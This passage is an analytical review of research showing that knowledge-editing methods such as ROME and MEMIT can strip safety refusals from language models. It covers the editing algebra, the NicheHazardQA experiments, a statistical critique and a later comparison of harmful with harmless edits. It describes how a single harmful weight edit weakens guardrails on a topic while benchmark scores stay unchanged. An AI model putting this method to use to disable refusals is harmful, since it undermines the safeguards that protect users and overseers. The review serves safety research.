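# "Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind": how knowledge editing weakens the safety guardrails of language models

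## How a fact is edited into a language model

Knowledge editing changes a small part of a trained language model so that it gives a new answer to a chosen question, without retraining the model. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) reported that one such edit can make a safety-trained model answer harmful questions it used to refuse, mostly on the topic of the edit. Each edit paired a harmful question with a harmful answer instead of changing an everyday fact. They call this content "accurate information" in the abstract, but the answers are accurate only in the sense that they correctly answer questions the model ought to refuse.

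People edit models because facts change and retraining a large model to correct one fact is expensive. For example, a model that learned the name of a company's chief executive in training will keep giving that name after the person leaves. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) mention other uses, such as keeping a search model up to date with breaking news or teaching a model about a company's own products.

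An edit request is short. The example on the code page for *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, a popular method, has a prompt ("plays the sport of"), a subject (LeBron James) and a new target (football). The statement is deliberately false because an unedited model gives false statements a low probability, so if the model produces this one afterwards, the edit must have worked. The edit is harmless because its content, though false, is innocuous. Hazra and colleagues created harmful edits by using a harmful question as the prompt, a phrase from that question as the subject and a harmful answer as the target.

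### Where the refusals are

The guardrails here are the model's trained tendency to refuse or deflect harmful requests. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is how it learns facts. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, which is also how it learns to refuse harmful requests. Both rounds of training adjust the same numbers, called the model's weights. A company can also put a separate filter around its product, but editing the model's weights does not change that filter.

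An edit aimed at a fact changes weights that refusals may also depend on. The best support for this comes from *SAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an editing method. In each layer it rewrites, the method protects internal signals that represent general knowledge and those from harmful questions that the model handles safely. Models edited this way gave fewer unsafe answers. But the method also steers each edit towards safe behaviour in another way, so the improvement doesn't show how much refusals depend on those layers.

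### A layer as a store of keys and values

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which adds information from earlier tokens to the list, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part contains two weight matrices. The first, together with a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's list into a vector k. The second, W, multiplies k, and the layer adds the result, Wk, to the token's list.

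Researchers who edit models treat W as a lookup table. The key is the vector k, which encodes the subject of the question. The value is the vector Wk, which encodes what the model retrieves about that subject. The table is only an analogy, because W is a single matrix and the model multiplies every key by all of it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, supported this view with an experiment called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the subject's tokens, so that the model tended to lose the answer. Then they ran the noisy prompt again, restored a single internal state to its clean value, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered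 the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

They concluded that middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name. This is a good guide to how the editing methods work, but a weaker guide to where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between locating a fact by causal tracing and editing it.

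### The rank-one update

ROME, the method Hazra and colleagues used for their main experiments, writes one fact into one matrix W. They applied it at layer 5 of Llama-2 chat models. To compute the key k, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after a range of short random texts and averages the values of k at the last token of the name. The rest of the question is not part of the key.

Next comes the new value, v*. A numerical search looks for a vector that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced it at that point. The search also carries a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that LeBron James remains a person and an athlete even if he now plays football. Nothing in the model has changed yet. The last step changes W, and in its simplest form, which Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give as the ROME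 update, it is a single line of algebra:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here W is the old matrix and Ŵ the new one. The layer currently returns Wk for the key k, so v* − Wk is the difference between the desired value and the current one. kᵀ is the key written as a row instead of a column, and kᵀk is the key's squared length, which is a single number. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of that row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

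Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v*, as intended. For any other key k′, the same algebra gives

Ŵk′ = Wk′ + (v* − Wk) × (kᵀk′) / (kᵀk)

The second term is the side effect. It is the whole intended change, scaled by how far k′ overlaps with k.

As a two-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v* = (1, 2). The gap is (0, 2), and the edited matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). It sends k to (1, 2) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, because that key is at right angles to k. But it also changes the output for (0.8, 0.6), which the edit was not meant to affect, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 2.2). That key overlaps with k by 0.8, so it receives 0.8 of the change, and a key with more overlap would receive more.

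This is only an illustration. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, and Hazra and colleagues did not measure any overlaps. But it suggests one way a harmful edit could spread within its topic. The key depends on the subject phrase, and other questions on the topic may contain the same phrase or a closely related one, so their keys could lie near the edited one.

### Weighting by other keys

ROME's original form is more careful than the formula above. Meng and colleagues looked for the matrix that returns v* for k while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible, measured by total squared error. The solution is

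Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The new symbol C is a matrix of statistics about other keys, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records which directions are most common among those keys. Multiplying k by the inverse of C turns the edit away from common directions and towards less common ones. If C is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the simple one.

If nine in ten of the stored keys in the example are (0.8, 0.6) and the tenth is (0.6, −0.8), the weighting moves the output for the common key only to about (0.8, 1.01), instead of (0.8, 2.2). But it shifts the second coordinate of the rare key's output by about 2.8, where the plain update would have shifted it by 1.2. The weighting therefore protects the outputs for keys that are common in the sample at the expense of those for rare keys. Requests for help with something harmful are presumably rare in Wikipedia,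 so it isn't obvious that the weighting would do much to protect refusals.

Hazra and colleagues seem to have switched it off. Their settings include "mom2_adjustment: false", and "mom2" most likely refers to the second moment, the statistical term for what C measures. They do not explain the entry, so this reading rests on the name alone. If it is right, their edits used the plain formula, which does nothing to limit how the change to W affects other keys. The search for v* still included its penalty, but that applies only to how the model describes the edited subject.

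### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many at once and spreads the change over several layers, for instance layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Meng and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% of the time with ROME edits applied one after another. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that the two methods optimize the same objective. ROME requires the new key to return its new value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a small error there in exchange for smaller errors on old keys. MEMIT's derivation contains a term to protect existing knowledge, built from the same kind of statistics as C, although Suresh and Hariharan write that it has none.

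*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this trade-off with a restriction. The method collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions that those keys do not use, and limits the edit to those directions. If (0.8, 0.6) were a protected key in the example above, the edit could act only along the direction at right angles to it. The key (1, 0) has a large enough component in that direction for the edit to work, and the output for (0.8, 0.6) would not change.

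In theory, an AlphaEdit edit leaves the sampled facts untouched. In practice, the protection is approximate. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the keys use it very little (in their experiments, an eigenvalue of no more than 0.01). Suresh and Hariharan found that the protection breaks down after several thousand edits. It also covers only the sample, which consists of encyclopedic facts and doesn't include refusals. Wang and colleagues tried to fill this gap by adding harmful questions to the protected set.

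### How researchers test an edit

Three tests have become standard. Suppose an edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player.

Efficacy measures whether the edit worked. Researchers usually give the model the edited prompt and check that it now assigns "baseball" a higher probability than "basketball". Generalization applies the same check to rephrased prompts, such as "What sport does Jordan play professionally?", to catch edits that work only for one wording. Specificity measures whether facts about similar subjects stay the same. For example, the model should still associate Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson with basketball.

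A score on one test means little without the others. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL by ordinary training on the new fact, efficacy was perfect, but the model got only 40.4% of the neighbouring facts right. ROME also had perfect efficacy, and the model still got 75.4% of the neighbouring facts right, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Generalization scores can also overstate how well an edit works. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that edited models can fail to recall the new fact when following a user's instructions, which is how most people use a chat model.

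The three tests only compare answers to factual questions, so a model could pass them all and still have stopped refusing harmful requests. Suresh and Hariharan point out that the original evaluation of AlphaEdit did not cover safety-relevant behaviour. Wang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once with only harmless edits and once with harmful edits making up half of the total. With the harmful edits included, efficacy rose from 99.3% to 99.8% and specificity from 65.2% to 73.3%, while generalization fell slightly, from 94.9% to 93.7%. Yet the share of harmful questions that drew an unsafe answer rose from 14.0% to 61.1%.

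## What the 2024 study did and what it found

Before 2024, research on the side effects of editing mostly tested whether neighbouring facts and general abilities survived an edit. Hazra and colleagues instead asked edited models harmful questions, and to their knowledge they were the first to do so. The four researchers, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design and the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, posted the paper in January 2024 and published the final version that August in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a companion volume to the association's annual conference.

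The study's main model was Llama-2-7B-chat, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. The effect was smaller in the other models tested, so the figures below come from the upper end of the results. All of the models date from 2023 or early 2024 and are small by current standards. A current model might respond differently to the same edit, so the figures are best read as historical results.

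### Building NicheHazardQA

The team wanted to know whether editing a model on one harmful question changes its answers to other questions on the same topic. Testing this required many harmful questions on each topic, so they built their own set, NicheHazardQA.

The researchers chose six sensitive topics and used Mistral-7B, which they treated as an unsafe model, to generate questions on each one. They then put every question to a safety-trained model and kept only those where its response raised an ethical concern. Other safety-trained models do not always raise such concerns. Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, gave unethical answers to a fair number of these questions before anyone had edited it.

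Mistral-7B also wrote the answers. The team passed each answer to ChatGPT (version 3.5) and kept it only if ChatGPT raised an ethical concern. This filter selects for harm, and the paper describes no step that checks whether an answer is true, although its abstract uses the phrase "accurate information". A few months later, in *Safety Arithmetic*, the same four researchers (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) called an edit "intentional" if its content is harmful and "unintentional" if its content is harmless but the model becomes less safe anyway. By those definitions, all the results in this section are about intentional edits.

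NicheHazardQA has about 500 questions, of which 378 belong to the six topics. The rest mix several topics, and the team left them out of the experiments. The largest topic, advanced technology for weapons, has 83 questions, and the smallest, on controlling the thoughts and emotions of learners, has 41. *Safety Arithmetic* explains that the team has kept the harmful answers private for safety reasons. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) includes the questions as a comparison set.

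The team also used two older sets. HarmfulQA, which Soujanya Poria had published with Rishabh Bhardwaj in 2023, has 1,960 harmful questions in ten broad subjects such as history, mathematics and business. DangerousQA is smaller, and its questions are blunter. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues introduced it as HarmfulQ in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022). They had an OpenAI model generate 200 questions from six adjectives, including "illegal" and "toxic", and removed near-duplicates by hand. It has no topic labels. Hazra and colleagues list fewer questions than the originals contain, 1,863 for HarmfulQA and 191 for DangerousQA.

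### One edit, then the other questions

In the main experiment, the same-topic test, the team picked one question at random from a topic and used ROME to write its harmful answer into the model. They then asked both the original and the edited model the topic's other questions. For the weapons topic, they made one edit and asked 82 test questions.

In the cross-topic test, the edited model answered questions from topics other than the one the edit concerned. It answered 150 questions for each NicheHazardQA edit, 30 from each of the other five topics, and 90 for each HarmfulQA edit. DangerousQA is not divided into topics, so it allowed only one test.

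The cross-topic test works as a control. If an edit damages the guardrails as a whole, the model's answers should get worse on every topic. If the damage stays close to the edited question, answers on the same topic should get worse while the others hardly change.

Shaikh and colleagues had labelled their models' answers by hand. Hazra and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer raised any ethical concern. The unethical-response rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 flagged, and the net change is the rate after the edit minus the rate before it.

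The researchers also tracked how the answer to each test question changed. The newly unethical share is the percentage of questions that the model answered acceptably before the edit and unethically after it. This share is usually larger than the net increase in unethical answers, because some answers improve. After the hate speech edit, for instance, 31.5% of answers became unethical and 2.7% became acceptable, a net increase of 28.8 percentage points.

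### Large effects within a topic

These are the same-topic results for Llama-2-7B-chat on NicheHazardQA. The last row gives simple averages of the six published rates, calculated for this report.

| Topic of the edit and the test | Questions in topic | Unethical before | Unethical after | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories and paranoia | 47 | 19.5% | 67.3% | +47.8 |
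| Advanced technology to create weapons | 83 | 35.3% | 74.3% | +39.0 |
| Fake news and propaganda | 54 | 30.1% | 66.0% | +35.9 |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 74 | 24.6% | 53.4% | +28.8 |
| Cruelty and violence | 79 | 30.7% | 52.5% | +21.8 |
| Control of learners' thoughts and emotions | 41 | 30.7% | 38.4% | +7.7 |
| Mean of the six topics | | 28.5% | 58.7% | +30.2 |

On average, one harmful edit about doubled the rate of unethical responses on its own topic. For the weapons topic, the percentages correspond to 29 unethical answers out of 82 before the edit and 61 after it. The rise for the topic of controlling learners was much smaller, at about three answers.

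The starting rates are high for a model with safety training, but they roughly agree with a later measurement by the same team. *Safety Arithmetic* reported that the unedited model gave unsafe answers to 31.55% of NicheHazardQA questions. GPT-4 judged the answers in both studies, so the two measurements are not independent.

The edits had little effect on questions from other topics. The mean cross-topic rate of unethical responses, again calculated from the published figures, rose from 31.4% to 33.8%. The contrast was clearest for the conspiracy edit, which raised the rate on conspiracy questions by 47.8 points, while the rate on the other five topics fell slightly, from 38.7% to 37.3%. The largest cross-topic rise was 4.8 points, after the edit on the control of learners.

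The net change in the cross-topic test was small because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. On average, 14.1% of answers went from acceptable to unethical, while 11.8% went from unethical to acceptable. In the same-topic test, almost all the changes were for the worse, with 33.0% of answers becoming unethical and only about 2.8% becoming acceptable. Quoting only the share of newly unethical answers would therefore greatly overstate the cross-topic effect.

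### The older question sets

The effect on HarmfulQA was much smaller. The mean same-topic rate rose from 21.7% to 24.8%. The rate rose from 22.4% to 32.7% in education and from 21.4% to 31.6% in social sciences, but it stayed the same in two of the ten subjects and fell in two others. One of those was health and medicine, where it fell from 10.8% to 8.8% after a harmful edit. The mean cross-topic rate barely changed, from 21.9% to 22.2%.

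On DangerousQA, the rate of unethical answers roughly doubled, from 3.7% to 7.9%. The relative increase was similar to that on NicheHazardQA, but the absolute increase was small, from seven unethical answers to fifteen out of 190.

Hazra and colleagues link the larger effects to the sensitivity of the topics and suggest that editing may have weakened the model's grasp of nuance on those topics. They propose using harmful edits to test a model's safety topic by topic with few resources. But sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. The cross-topic questions in NicheHazardQA are just as sensitive as the same-topic ones, since they come from the same pool, but the model's answers to them got only slightly worse. The effect seems to depend on how close a question is to the edit.

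Similarity between questions may also help explain the weak result on HarmfulQA. HarmfulQA groups its questions by academic subject, so two harmful questions under history may have little else in common. NicheHazardQA groups its questions by the kind of harm, and two questions about weapons are likely to share words and ideas. This would fit the overlapping-keys explanation, but it is only a plausible guess because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

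### Capability tests did not pick it up

Hazra and colleagues tested whether an edit that doubles the rate of unethical answers also makes the model worse at other things. They ran the original model and five edited ones through two common benchmarks. The five included the models with the highest and the lowest unethical-response rates from NicheHazardQA and from HarmfulQA.

The first benchmark, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam on many academic and professional subjects. The original model scored 46.86%, and the edited models scored between 46.61% and 46.85%. The NicheHazardQA model with the most unethical answers scored a quarter of a percentage point below the original.

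The second, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Under one scoring method, the original model got 29.87% and the edited models got between 29.25% and 30.11%. Under the other, the original got 45.16% and the edited models got between 44.31% and 45.49%. All the edited models scored within one percentage point of the original, and the standard error on each score is about 1.5 points, so the differences could easily be noise.

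The stable scores aren't surprising, since ROME changes one matrix in one layer and neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses requests. But a developer who checked an edited model only with MMLU and TruthfulQA would have no reason to suspect that it now gave unethical answers to three-quarters of the harmful questions on one topic.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that malicious edits reliably produced wrong or unsafe answers while largely preserving the models' general capabilities, which makes the edits hard to detect. But its results also suggest that checking whether unrelated answers had stayed the same would have had a good chance of revealing a change. On three newer models with seven or eight billion weights, ROME scored only between 41% and 50% for locality, the benchmark's counterpart to the specificity test.

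### More severe answers, and more edits

The rates show only whether an answer is unethical, not how bad it is. When the team read the answers, they found that the edited model's were often worse. They write that where the original model might hint at a stereotype, the edited one could produce an openly discriminatory statement. The difference in severity would matter most for questions that the model answered unethically both before and after the edit. These made up about a quarter of the same-topic questions in NicheHazardQA, and they add nothing to the net change even if the answers get much worse.

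There is little evidence for this. The team gives two example pairs of answers but no severity scores, and acknowledges that judging severity is partly subjective. In one pair, the printed part of the original answer rejects the question's premise, so the pair looks more like an acceptable answer becoming unethical than an unethical answer getting worse. The observation may well be right, but testing it requires counting how often answers get worse, ideally using readers who don't know which model wrote which answer.

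The team also tried two, three and four edits. For cruelty and violence, the newly unethical share kept rising, as it would if each harmful edit weakened the guardrails further. For weapons and for the control of learners, it rose with the second edit and then fell. On DangerousQA it rose with the number of edits, but only from 4.7% to about 5.4%, a difference of roughly one answer. Most of the damage in these experiments was already present after the first edit.

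## How well the numbers hold up

The topic-by-topic results above are for Llama-2-7B-chat edited with ROME. Hazra and colleagues also edited three other models, tried MEMIT in place of ROME, and ran some tests with an added instruction to think step by step. They compare these runs using the newly unethical share averaged over the six topics, a figure that makes the effect look larger and more consistent than it was.

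### A count that ignores improvements

The newly unethical share leaves out answers that improve, so it would exceed zero even if an edit did nothing, provided the model's answers or the judge's verdicts vary between runs. The net change includes those improvements, so chance changes in either direction tend to cancel out.

Suppose a model faces 100 harmful questions. It always answers 50 of them acceptably and 10 unethically. The other 40 are borderline, with an even chance of either outcome. On a typical first run, the model gives 30 unethical answers, 20 of them to borderline questions. If the unedited model answers all 100 questions again, about 10 borderline answers will switch from acceptable to unethical and about 10 will switch the other way. The newly unethical share is then 10%, but the net change is zero. If an edit also made the model answer unethically five of the 50 questions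 it used to answer acceptably every time, the newly unethical share would be 15% and the net change 5 points.

When the team edited Llama-2-13B-chat, a larger version of their main model, and tested it on HarmfulQA, an average of 6.3% of same-topic answers became unethical. Yet the overall rate of unethical answers was 8.3% both before and after the edits.

The table gives both figures for every same-topic run on NicheHazardQA. The newly unethical shares are the paper's own averages, rounded. The net changes and the last column are calculated from the paper's topic-by-topic rates. So are the before and after averages in the first two rows and the "before" average in the last row.

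| Model | Method | Newly unethical | Before | After | Net change (points) | Topics that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 33.0% | 28.5% | 58.7% | +30.2 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | ROME | 13.2% | 9.1% | 15.8% | +6.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 13.5% | 30.0% | 32.8% | +2.8 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemma-7B | ROME | 18.9% | 16.2% | 24.2% | +8.0 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 21.2% | 28.0% | 35.0% | +7.0 | 5 of 6 |
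| Llama-2-7B, step by step | ROME | 27.1% | 19.9% | 33.8% | +13.9 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-2-7B, step by step | MEMIT | 13.2% | 19.9% | 19.7% | −0.2 | 2 of 6 |

The choice of measure matters most when comparing editing methods. A MEMIT edit did about two-thirds as much damage to Llama-2-7B as a ROME edit when measured by the newly unethical share, but less than a quarter as much when measured by the net change. With step-by-step prompting, the newly unethical share after a MEMIT edit was still 13.2%, but the model was no less safe overall than before the edit.

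### Other models

The effect on Llama-2-13B is small but fairly consistent. The rate rose in all six topics, by between one and eight answers each, while the average on other topics fell from 11.2% to 10.7%. So the damage was again concentrated in the edited topics. The model also started from a much lower rate than the 7B model, and its relative increase of about three-quarters isn't so far from the 7B model's doubling.

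Other work also suggests that larger models withstand editing better. Li et al. (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, found this across a range of tests. They also found that editing significantly weakened the safety of even safety-trained models. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* compares the two Llama-2 sizes on harmful requests for pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and finds the 13B model generally more resilient after editing.

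A configuration setting might also explain the 13B result. Hazra and colleagues print one table of ROME settings for both model sizes, including "v_loss_layer: 31". This setting determines which layer's output ROME uses when it searches for the new value v*. Counting from zero, layer 31 is the last layer of the 7B model, but the 13B model has 40 layers. If the team used the printed value for both, the search in the larger model used the output of an intermediate layer, and the edits may have been weaker.

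The paper reports no efficacy scores for any run, so readers can't tell whether a small effect means that the guardrails held or that the edit itself failed. The same doubt applies to Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and the MEMIT edits.

For Mistral-7B, the average increase in unethical answers comes from a single topic. The hate speech edit raised the rate of such answers from 11.0% to 39.4%, while the rate across the other five topics fell by an average of 2.4 points, including a drop from 47.2% to 23.5% after the fake news edit. Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, gave far more unethical answers after the edits on conspiracy theories (4.2% to 36.2%) and cruelty (26.2% to 47.6%), but far fewer after the weapons edit (37.3% to 8.5%).

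Hazra and colleagues do not discuss these falls, which are nearly as large as the rises in the main experiment. Editing a harmful answer into a model may sometimes make it more cautious about the topic. Or the edit may have damaged the model's output, causing confused answers that GPT-4 did not count as unethical. Reading the answers would show which explanation is right. Without that check, the large rises in these two models are also hard to interpret, because whatever caused the falls may have affected the rises too.

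### One edit per topic

The main results appear to rest on a single randomly drawn edit for each topic. This is probably the most serious statistical weakness, because the questions within a topic differ and another edit might have done much more or much less damage. The weapons result, for example, measures the effect of one edit on 82 answers, so it can't show what a typical weapons edit would do.

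The test sets are also small, although this matters less for the largest effects. After the weapons edit, 33 of the 82 answers turned unethical and one turned acceptable. The 95% confidence interval for the net change of 39 points runs from about 28 to 50 points. This interval accounts for the limited number of test questions but not for the choice of edit, so the real uncertainty is wider. On the topic of controlling learners, judging by the percentages, six answers got worse and three got better, which could easily happen by chance.

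### No repeat run and no harmless edit

The simplest way to measure chance variation is to ask the unedited model the same questions twice. Hazra and colleagues don't report doing this, and they don't give their sampling settings, so it isn't clear how much the answers would vary by chance.

The tables report unedited Llama-2-7B twice, with the ROME results and with the MEMIT results. Its average rate of unethical answers is nearly the same in both, at 28.5% and 28.0%, but its rate on conspiracy theories is 19.5% in one and 33.3% in the other. Those percentages fit nine unethical answers out of 46 and twelve out of 36. Asking fewer questions can't produce three more unethical answers, and the one question left out of the ROME test could account for only one of them. Some answers, or GPT-4's verdicts on them, must have changed between the two tests even though the model was unedited in both.

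This kind of random variation could explain many of the smaller net changes in the table, but it doesn't explain the main result well. Random variation should move answers in both directions, but in the main same-topic test about twelve times as many answers got worse as got better.

The team never made a harmless edit, such as changing an innocuous fact using the same subject phrase, and then asked the same harmful questions. Without that control, the main result can't separate the effect of the harmful answer from the effect of altering the weights at all. The cross-topic results rule out heavy damage to the guardrails in general, but a harmless edit might also have made the model less likely to refuse related questions. Later experiments make this comparison.

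### A single judge

The paper does not report checking GPT-4's verdicts against human judgments. If GPT-4 made errors at the same rates before and after an edit, they would make a real effect look smaller but would not create one. For example, if it wrongly flagged 20% of acceptable answers and missed 10% of unethical ones, a true rise of 30 percentage points in unethical answers would be measured as 21.

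GPT-4's judging errors could differ between the original and edited models. An edited model might drop its usual warnings or adopt the tone of the harmful answer, and GPT-4 might then flag a reply whose content was no worse than the original model's. The instruction given to GPT-4 is broad enough to allow this. People could estimate the size of the effect by marking a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

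### Rows that do not add up

The rate of unethical answers after editing should equal the share of answers that stayed unethical plus the share that became unethical. The main results for Llama-2-7B match this, apart from rounding.

In the MEMIT results, the share of answers that stayed unethical and the share that became unethical don't add up to the reported rate of unethical answers after the edit. For conspiracy theories, the two shares are 25.0% and 27.8%, which total 52.8%, but the reported rate is 48.9%. The most likely reason is that the figures cover different numbers of questions, since the two shares fit a total of 36 questions and the reported rate fits 47. If only questions with an answer both before and after the edit were counted, the average net change for MEMIT would be about +8.5 points instead of +7.0.

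The step-by-step results for MEMIT contain what looks like a misplaced decimal point. For cruelty, they list 24.0% of answers as staying unethical, although only 14.3% were unethical to begin with. A figure of 2.4% would fit the rest of the row. The paper also gives the average starting rate as 18.87%, while its rows average 19.87%. With the printed average, the net change would be +0.8 points instead of −0.2, which is still close to zero. These slips don't affect the main result, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between the runs.

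### Why did the unedited model do so badly?

The starting rate of about 28% for Llama-2-7B-chat roughly matches the same team's later measurement but is far above what others have found. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, report an unsafe score of 0.02, meaning that 2% of the model's answers to plainly harmful requests were unsafe.

The two tests differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Xu and Sheng used requests from JailbreakBench, a public safety test, and told their judge, GPT-4o, to mark an answer unsafe if it was harmful. Some NicheHazardQA questions are less direct, such as how a school of philosophy could serve a hateful purpose. A model can respond with a general discussion that neither refuses nor gives much practical help. A judge looking for any ethical concern might well flag such an answer.

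Another possibility is that the team left out the chat format. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where the user's turn begins and ends. Without those markers, a model may treat a question as text to continue, and it may refuse less reliably. Hazra and colleagues do not say whether they used the format.

Suresh and Hariharan had a related problem in their work on AlphaEdit. Their standard test gave chat models plain text without the chat format, and the models often cut their responses short or stopped immediately. They suspected that the missing format was the cause, and attributed the low scores to the prompts rather than to failed edits.

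A missing format probably doesn't fully explain the 28%. In the same study, the unedited model gave unethical answers to only 3.7% of the blunt questions in DangerousQA. If the team used the same format throughout, as seems likely, the model could still refuse most harmful requests in that format. A good part of the difference must then come from the wording of the questions and the breadth of the judge's instruction.

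A missing chat format could still affect the size of the main result. The original and edited models presumably received their questions in the same form, so the missing format alone would not explain why harmful answers rose after editing. But it might weaken refusals enough for one edit to overcome them, and the same edit might have less effect on a model used normally. Repeating the experiment with the chat format would test this.

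### The result that survives

The step-by-step run with ROME comes closest to repeating the main experiment. It used the same model and editing method, but the added instruction changed the prompt and lowered the starting rate to 19.9%. The average net change was less than half as large as in the main experiment. The rate for cruelty fell 3.6 points instead of rising 21.8, and the rate for controlling learners also fell.

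In the other four topics (hate speech, fake news, conspiracy theories and weapons), the rate rose by 17 to 30 points, compared with 29 to 48 points in the main run. Chance or a few misjudged answers are unlikely to explain rises this large in both runs. This is good evidence that a single harmful edit with ROME can greatly weaken Llama-2-7B-chat's guardrails on the topic of the edit, but the average of 30 points is too uncertain to use as a general estimate of the effect.

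The evidence for a similar effect is suggestive for Llama-2-13B but weak for Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and MEMIT. In those three cases, the average changes are small, and the results vary so much between topics that a different choice of edits could plausibly have reversed them.

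## Whether harmful content or the weight change does the damage

The original study wrote only harmful answers into its models, so its main result has two possible explanations. The harmful answer may teach the model to comply with that question and similar ones. Alternatively, the answer's content may hardly matter, because any change to the edited weights disturbs the refusals that depend on them.

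Which explanation is right matters to anyone who edits a model for ordinary reasons, such as a company that only updates the names of chief executives. Such edits carry little risk if harmful content does the damage, but if the weight change does it, every edit makes the model somewhat less safe. Both explanations could also be partly right.

### Fifty harmful edits in a thousand

Wang and colleagues compared harmful and harmless edits in the paper that introduced SAME. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta, 1,000 times in a row and varied how many of the edits were harmful. The harmless edits came from CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false facts. They created the harmful edits by pairing 500 questions from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions, with compliant answers written by GPT-5. They made the edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and neuron-level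 sequential editing (NSE), a method for long series of edits.

The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test questions that got an unsafe answer. An automatic classifier labeled each answer as safe or unsafe.

| Edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | NSE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| 1,000 harmless | 12.4% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| 950 harmless and 50 harmful | 25.9% | 28.7% | 45.0% |
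| 900 harmless and 100 harmful | 32.6% | 37.1% | 39.1% |
| 100 harmful only | 34.3% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| 500 harmless and 500 harmful | 55.4% | 54.7% | 61.1% |

A thousand harmless edits barely changed how often the model gave unsafe answers. The published percentages fit a test of 700 questions, on which the model gave 86 unsafe answers before editing and between 87 and 98 after the harmless edits. That difference could easily be chance. But when 50 of the 1,000 edits were harmful, the rate of unsafe answers more than doubled with every editing method. The total number of edits was the same, so it can't explain the rise.

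The rows with 100 harmful edits also suggest that not every weight change weakens the refusals. When 900 harmless edits were added, the rate of unsafe responses was lower with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and only about four points higher with NSE.

The results for two models from Alibaba are similar but less uniform. The rate for Qwen3-4B-Instruct was 9.7% before editing and between 8.7% and 9.6% after 1,000 harmless edits. With 50 harmful edits included, it reached 23.6% with AlphaEdit and 25.7% with NSE, but only 10.9% with MEMIT. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the rate was between 11.7% and 13.0% with harmless edits alone and between 17.9% and 24.3% with 50 harmful ones included.

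In one case, the attack success rate fell as the share of harmful edits rose. With AlphaEdit, Qwen3-4B gave unsafe answers to 53.6% of the questions when 200 of the 1,000 edits were harmful, but to only 31.0% when 500 were. Wang and colleagues found that the model had lost much of its general knowledge and tended to give vague answers, which count as safe. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign that editing has damaged the model.

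### The answer or the question?

Wang and colleagues don't say whether the test included any of the questions they had edited. If it did, part of the rise would only show that the edits had worked. But even if all 50 edited questions were among the 700 test questions, they could add only about seven points to the rate. The rate rose by 13 to 31 points, so the damage must have spread to other questions. The results with 500 harmful edits are harder to interpret, because the edited questions could make up most of the test.

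The comparison also matches the number of edits but not their size. Making a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request may take a larger weight change than making it name the wrong city, and the paper doesn't report how large the changes were.

A more basic difficulty is that harmful edits differ from harmless ones in both the question they target and the answer they insert. Because the keys overlap, editing the answer to one harmful question may affect the model's responses to others, whatever the new answer is. Inserting a false fact about a footballer probably doesn't have the same effect, because it is too far from those questions. Separating the effect of the question from that of the answer would require harmless edits on sensitive subjects.

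### Harmless edits on sensitive topics

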